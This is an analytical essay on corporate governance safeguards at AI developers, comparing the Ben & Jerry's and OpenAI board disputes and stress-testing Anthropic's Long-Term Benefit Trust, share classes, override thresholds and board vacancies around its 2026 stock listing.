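In July 2021 the Ben & Jerry's board, chaired by Anuradha Mittal, announced over Unilever's objections that it would not renew the licence of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's ice cream in Israel. Opponents boycotted both companies, several American states sold their Unilever securities, and the two sides went to court. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, estimates that Unilever's market value fell by $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. The boycott probably didn't cause the whole fall, because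 investors also disliked Unilever's failed bid for GlaxoSmithKline's consumer business in January 2022.

The directors didn't get what they wanted either. In 2022, before the licence ran out, Unilever overrode them and gave the Israeli company everything it needed to sell the ice cream indefinitely. Unilever later removed Ben & Jerry's chief executive, and Ben & Jerry's accused it of doing so because he supported the brand's activism. Co-founder Jerry Greenfield quit during the dispute. In 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream business, so the board can no longer harm Unilever.

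Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble" because the guardians harmed investors and also brought about the opposite of what they intended. They think OpenAI's old board did the same. It put the whole company at risk, yet Altman stayed, most of the directors who had opposed him left, and several safety-minded researchers later departed to start possible competitors.

The comparison rests on only two cases, and Fried isn't a complete outsider, because he gave expert evidence in a related arbitration. If the outside review was right that trust was the issue, OpenAI's directors weren't mainly trying to make AI safer. Nobody can know how safe OpenAI would have been if they had done nothing. But both boards could clearly announce a decision only to depend on other people to carry it out. Ben & Jerry's board depended on Unilever, which controlled the operations, and OpenAI's board depended on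 staff who could leave.

A charter can go years without a public dispute and still be risky. By 2020, Ben & Jerry's had gone 20 years without one, and a reviewer might have called its arrangement adequate. The danger appeared when directors were willing to use their powers in public. Fried told Gioino that designers should look past the current directors and "imagine successors who are not as congenial". He doesn't expect OpenAI's present board to do "anything crazy", but thinks its directors are hardly more constrained than those of 2023.

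Following his advice, a tester could first imagine foundation directors who believe that all AI development should stop. These directors appoint like-minded people to the safety committee, which then halts every release. Investors can't vote the foundation's directors out, whereas a supermajority of Anthropic's stockholders can end that company's trust. Some people would welcome the halt, but staff and investors would probably resist it as they did in 2023, which would again test whether the foundation could use its legal powers in practice.

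A successor might instead want to give those powers up. The memorandum lets the foundation's board decide whether to part with the Class N shares, on which the foundation's control depends. The foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, or to an amendment that removes its sole right to appoint directors. That requirement doesn't explicitly cover giving up the shares, though doing so would probably count as a change of control. It also doesn't include a veto, so an attorney general who objected might have to go to court within three weeks.

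The attorneys general will also have successors, because California and Delaware both elect theirs. Fried suspects that OpenAI will ask for changes to the October 2025 agreement if the company's structure makes it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price. California's memorandum can end whenever both sides consent in writing, so a test of it should include an attorney general who wants to consent.

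## Anthropic's trust and its 2026 stock market listing

Anthropic has never been a charity, so the attorneys general who questioned OpenAI's restructuring had no comparable authority over Anthropic's charter. Outsiders got a chance to test its governance because a company that sells shares to the public has to describe who controls it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) described the structure on 26 October, and the share sale closed on 20 November, which left 25 days to test the structure before it took effect.

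### Who votes on what

Anthropic now has five classes of stock:

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | General stockholder matters, with 49.9% of the vote |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few specified matters |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | General stockholder matters, with 50.1% of the vote |
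| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing four of the seven directors |

The general stockholder vote decides only three of Anthropic's seven board seats. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), citing the final prospectus, explains that the trust elects the other four through a separate right it has held since February. This right prevents the founders from choosing most of the board, but it doesn't allow the trustees to win an ordinary stockholder vote. Amazon owns 14.6% of the stock and Google 13.4%, but neither can vote on general matters. Anthropic told buyers of Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote.

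Under the filing, the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article, describes a power to block major decisions, but that may only mean blocking them through the board. Under the certificate of incorporation that loops examined in October, Anthropic had to notify the trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares. The trustees could then ask their directors to stop the transfer, and replace any who refused. The outcome of a dispute over a dangerous model would therefore depend on who sat on the board and who decided whether the model was capable enough to require notifying the trust.

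### Replacing trustees, founders and the chief executive

The trust has five trustee seats, one of which was vacant when Anthropic filed the final prospectus. Trustees choose new trustees by majority vote, after giving notice to the board's nominating committee. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit.

So far, these rules have worked well for ordinary departures. Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023 after a year-long search. Only one of them, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, was still a trustee in October 2026. According to Lichtenberg, the other three trustees at that time were Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

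A harder test would be a two-to-two split among the four trustees over whether to renew one member's term. The tie would keep that member in place if trustees stay until someone replaces them, but remove them if trustees leave when the year ends. In the second case, a trust that stayed divided could shrink every year. The trust agreement needs a rule for what happens when a renewal vote is tied.

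The founders' share belongs to their company, so no founder can leave it to an heir. If that company has seven founders, four can direct its vote; if it has three, two can. The share lapses if the company has fewer than three founders for 90 days. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, the board will divide into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term.

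If seven directors are split into groups of two, two and three, with one group facing election each year, someone who won every election would need two annual meetings to replace a majority of the board. Delaware law also normally prevents stockholders from removing directors on such a board without cause. Anthropic has long worried about AI falling into authoritarian or nefarious hands, and staggered terms slow down a hostile buyer. They would equally slow down stockholders who wanted to replace a bad board. As long as the trust elects four directors, a buyer can't win a majority, no matter how many meetings pass. The staggered terms matter most if the trust has lost its power to elect those four.

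The board can dismiss the chief executive, so the trust's four directors could replace Dario Amodei without the founders' agreement. But OpenAI's directors learned in 2023 that a dismissal lasts only if the company has enough money, enough staff and a willing successor.

Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from the listing, and its contracts require about $70.7 billion in the year from 30 September, so suppliers couldn't quickly leave a new chief executive short of money. They do have contractual rights over when Anthropic can draw some of its financing and what happens if it doesn't pay rent. Zinner points out that having these rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to apply pressure. Directors planning to dismiss a chief executive would still need to read the contracts first.

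Finding a successor could be difficult. The obvious internal candidates include the other founders, among them Amodei's sister Daniela, the company's president and board chair. They might refuse the job or leave with him. The trustees and directors could reduce this risk by agreeing on an emergency successor from outside the founding group while relations are still good.

The trust's share has no expiry date, but Anthropic has planned for the possibility that it passes to a holder with no obligation to the company's mission. According to KSL, directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose.

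The new holder could weaken this protection by removing four directors and appointing more obedient ones. Those directors would still have a duty to balance profit against the public benefit, but that duty is hard to enforce. Experts told ABC News that Anthropic already has wide leeway in deciding how to measure whether it benefits society.

A stronger rule would cancel the share's special votes as soon as the share left the trust. If stockholders then elected those four directors in the general vote, the founders' share would decide all seven seats. The rule would keep out a hostile stranger but give the founders the whole board, so drafters would have to decide which risk worried them more.

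### Three trustees and four directors

Four trustees are in office, so three make a majority. If they elect directors by the same rule they use to elect each other, three trustees can choose most of the board of a company worth more than $1 trillion. Together with the four founders who can direct the founders' share, they can choose all seven directors.

*Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Stubbs filled one of two open places in October. The trust had been down to three members since August. During those weeks, two trustees could have chosen the directors if a majority means most of the sitting trustees, but all three would have had to agree if it means most of the five places.

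Small bodies can work well, and there is no sign that anyone has captured this one. But annual terms make capture easier, because three like-minded trustees could renew each other indefinitely and drop a dissenter within a year. Judges on Germany's constitutional court serve a single 12-year term, so nobody can use reappointment to reward or punish them. The drawback is that a bad choice lasts 12 years.

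The company also has some access to the process of choosing trustees. Because a single holder, the trust, controls most board seats, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and doesn't require its nominating committee to be fully independent. Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee, which hears about new trustees before the trust appoints them. This notice gives Amodei, a founder, time to argue against a candidate who might be difficult, though it doesn't give her a veto.

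The trust's latest vacancy arose because the company hired a trustee who was supposed to check it. In January, Anthropic (2026) announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, had joined the trust. He left in August to become the company's first chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that Anthropic was rewarding him or trying to weaken the trust, and companies often recruit people they have come to know and respect. Still, a tester should ask what would stop a less scrupulous chief executive from offering a job to the most troublesome trustee. The trust could require trustees to wait two years after leaving before joining the company, although this might deter some good candidates.

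Trustees can also lose control without anyone replacing them, if they can't tell when the company's reports leave something out. Anthropic's registration statement lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise the trust should have. The first trustees included the safety researcher Paul Christiano, but none of the four trustees in October 2026 was mainly an AI safety researcher. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance and not for AI safety. He expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, which would make the trustees' safety expertise more important.

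### Who can overrule the trust

In its 2023 announcement, Anthropic called the trust an experiment and the provisions that let stockholders overrule the trustees a "failsafe". The required supermajorities would rise as the trust gained power. By then the company would have more experience and less need to revise the design, and wrongly overriding the trust would do more harm. Anthropic didn't publish the thresholds.

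Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran AI Lab Watch, a website that monitored AI developers' safety practices, argued in 2024 that the trust might be powerless. If stockholders could overrule the trustees whenever they strongly objected, the trust could do only what stockholders would tolerate. Outsiders could not rule this out without knowing how many stockholders had to agree and what else the trust agreement allowed.

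He then obtained the certificate of incorporation and its earlier versions from the state of Delaware. In AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, he reported that the voting thresholds were the only moderately important news. All his concerns remained in some form, though finding nothing worse slightly reassured him.

By late 2025, stockholders could overrule the trust in two ways. The first required 85% of all voting stock. The second required the agreement of holders of 75% of the founders' shares, half of the first series of preferred stock, and 75% of the other voting preferred stock. Anyone with just over 15% of the votes could block the first, and holders of just over a quarter of the founders' shares could block the second. Amazon and Google had no voting shares, so they couldn't have voted to overrule the trust.

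The thresholds were too high for a few angry investors to meet, which answers part of Stein-Perlman's criticism. But if the founders and most investors had agreed that the trust was costing them too much, they could have removed it. The failsafe was therefore most dangerous when everyone with money at stake wanted the same thing, which is also when the trust would be most needed.

The listing changed who holds this power. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can now overrule the trust. If he is right, people who work for the company can remove a check on it, possibly without the agreement of the outside investors who once had a say.

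An employee vote is a good defence against a hostile buyer, because many employees would refuse to give an outsider control, but it works poorly if popular founders quarrel with the trustees. OpenAI's staff could back Sam Altman only by threatening to resign. Anthropic's employees also have votes under the charter, so founders who won their support could use those votes to change the rules permanently.

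To test this power, drafters should suppose that the trust's directors halt a profitable release and the founders call for an override the next day. They can then ask how many employees have to agree, whether the vote is secret, and how soon the result takes effect. A six-month delay would give both sides time to explain themselves, but it would also keep the trust in place for that long even if it was doing harm.

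Anthropic has a reasonable case for keeping some way to overrule the trustees. The trustees choose their own successors, so no election can correct a series of bad choices. The company also told investors that it wants to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". A trust that nobody could overrule would be open to Fried and Reiter's objection to self-appointed mission guardians. Three misguided trustees could damage the company for years, perhaps without making AI any safer.

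Giving so much of the override to the founders is harder to justify. Anthropic describes them as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They have thought about it longer than anyone else, and each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, which gives them less personal reason to chase profit. However, giving away shares doesn't reduce their control much. According to Lichtenberg, founders can keep their say over the founders' share even after giving away 98% of their stock. Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). The flexibility is safe as long as the founders remain the people Anthropic describes, so drafters should also test the override in a scenario where the founders have changed their minds.

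### The empty board seat

The trustees are separate from the company's directors, and both bodies had vacancies in early October 2026. The vacancy on the board, which affected its votes, arose when Jay Kreps, a director elected by the trust, resigned in May. The trust had announced on 14 April that it had appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, as a director. Morley and colleagues had described a trust that would elect a gradually increasing number of directors, but the trust filled all four of its board seats, and held a working majority, for less than seven weeks.

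The trust had elected three of the six remaining directors (Narasimhan, Reed Hastings and Chris Liddell), and stockholders had elected the other three (Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi). If the two groups had disagreed over whether to postpone a release, Dario Amodei's extra vote as chief executive would have broken the tie.

In a vote on his own dismissal, his conflict of interest would have barred him from using the extra vote. But the clause on ties took away only that vote, so he might still have cast his ordinary one. The vacancy made the outcome depend on whether he did. If he had voted, a three-to-three tie would have left him in office. If he hadn't, the trust's directors would have dismissed him by three votes to two.

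Directors need not vote in blocs. Razavi represented investors, and any of the trust's directors might have agreed with Amodei. Amodei also could not prolong the vacancy, because the trustees could have restored their majority by electing a director. In the example of the invented safety committee, the chief executive could prolong a vacancy by refusing to nominate anyone.

It is unclear whether the tie-breaking rule survived the listing, or whether the trust has filled Kreps's seat. If the seat has been filled, the rule hardly matters, because seven directors can tie only when someone is absent or abstains. If the seat is empty and the rule remains, the chief executive can decide a tied vote. If the seat is empty and the rule is gone, a tie defeats the proposal and management carries on as before, which will often suit the chief executive just as well.

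Before the listing, investors elected one of the three directors the trust didn't choose. The founders' share now decides all three seats, so a tied vote is more likely to be between the founders' directors and the trust's.

Zinner adds that one of the trust's four seats has an additional approval requirement. A tester would want to know who gives that approval and what happens if they don't. If the founders or the existing board had that power, they could keep the seat empty, and the trust would securely control only three of the seven seats.

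Even without outside interference, a vacancy on the trust can leave a board seat unfilled. Five trustees can't tie if they all vote, but when only four remain, two can block every candidate for director. If a director resigned during such a dispute, the board would be down to six, and the old rule would give the chief executive the deciding vote. Hiring a trustee away from the trust, as Anthropic did in August, can therefore weaken the trust's control of the board, even unintentionally.

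The simplest fix would suspend the casting vote whenever one of the trust's board seats is empty, so that ties preserve the status quo. Another would let the trust's remaining directors share the empty seat's votes, which Delaware law permits if the certificate provides for it. Three directors would cast four votes, and nobody would gain from the vacancy. But if three of the trust's seats were empty, one director would cast four of the seven votes, so the rule would need a minimum number of directors or a deadline for filling seats.

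### What outside readers achieved

Outside critics found weaknesses by reading public records. One reader paid Delaware $60 for the 2025 certificate and noticed a clause that could have limited the trust's directors even if all four of their seats were filled. For certain matters listed in an unpublished agreement with investors, the board needed either the vote of the investors' director or the votes of at least 61% of the serving directors. Four of seven directors is 57%, so the trust's directors couldn't have approved those matters alone.

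Anthropic had removed this clause by the time loops read the certificate in October 2026. Nothing connects the reader to the removal. Companies commonly end investors' special rights before listing, which explains the removal just as well.

Loops also called for Anthropic to publish the trust agreement and a separate voting agreement. The trust appeared to be a party to the voting agreement, which might have committed the trust to choosing directors in a particular way. On 22 October, Bilanz was still reporting that the trust's terms were undisclosed. Anthropic made its filing public four days later. The final prospectus set out the number of trustees, their terms, how they choose new members and whom they must notify.

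Those disclosures answered several of the critics' questions, but American securities law would have required Anthropic to describe who controls it even if the critics hadn't asked. Loops had predicted that the listing might make the agreements public. It is less clear whether Anthropic has published the full trust agreement, which testers would need to work out what happens when the trustees' vote is tied or a trustee's term expires.

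The complaint by loops about the vacant board seat also did not lead to Stubbs's appointment two weeks later, since Stubbs joined the trust rather than the board. Questioning was more effective before 2023, when Anthropic asked outside lawyers to look for weaknesses in the trust's design and could still rewrite it on its own. But those lawyers worked for the company, so they had less reason than Stein-Perlman to ask whether its owners had kept too much power.
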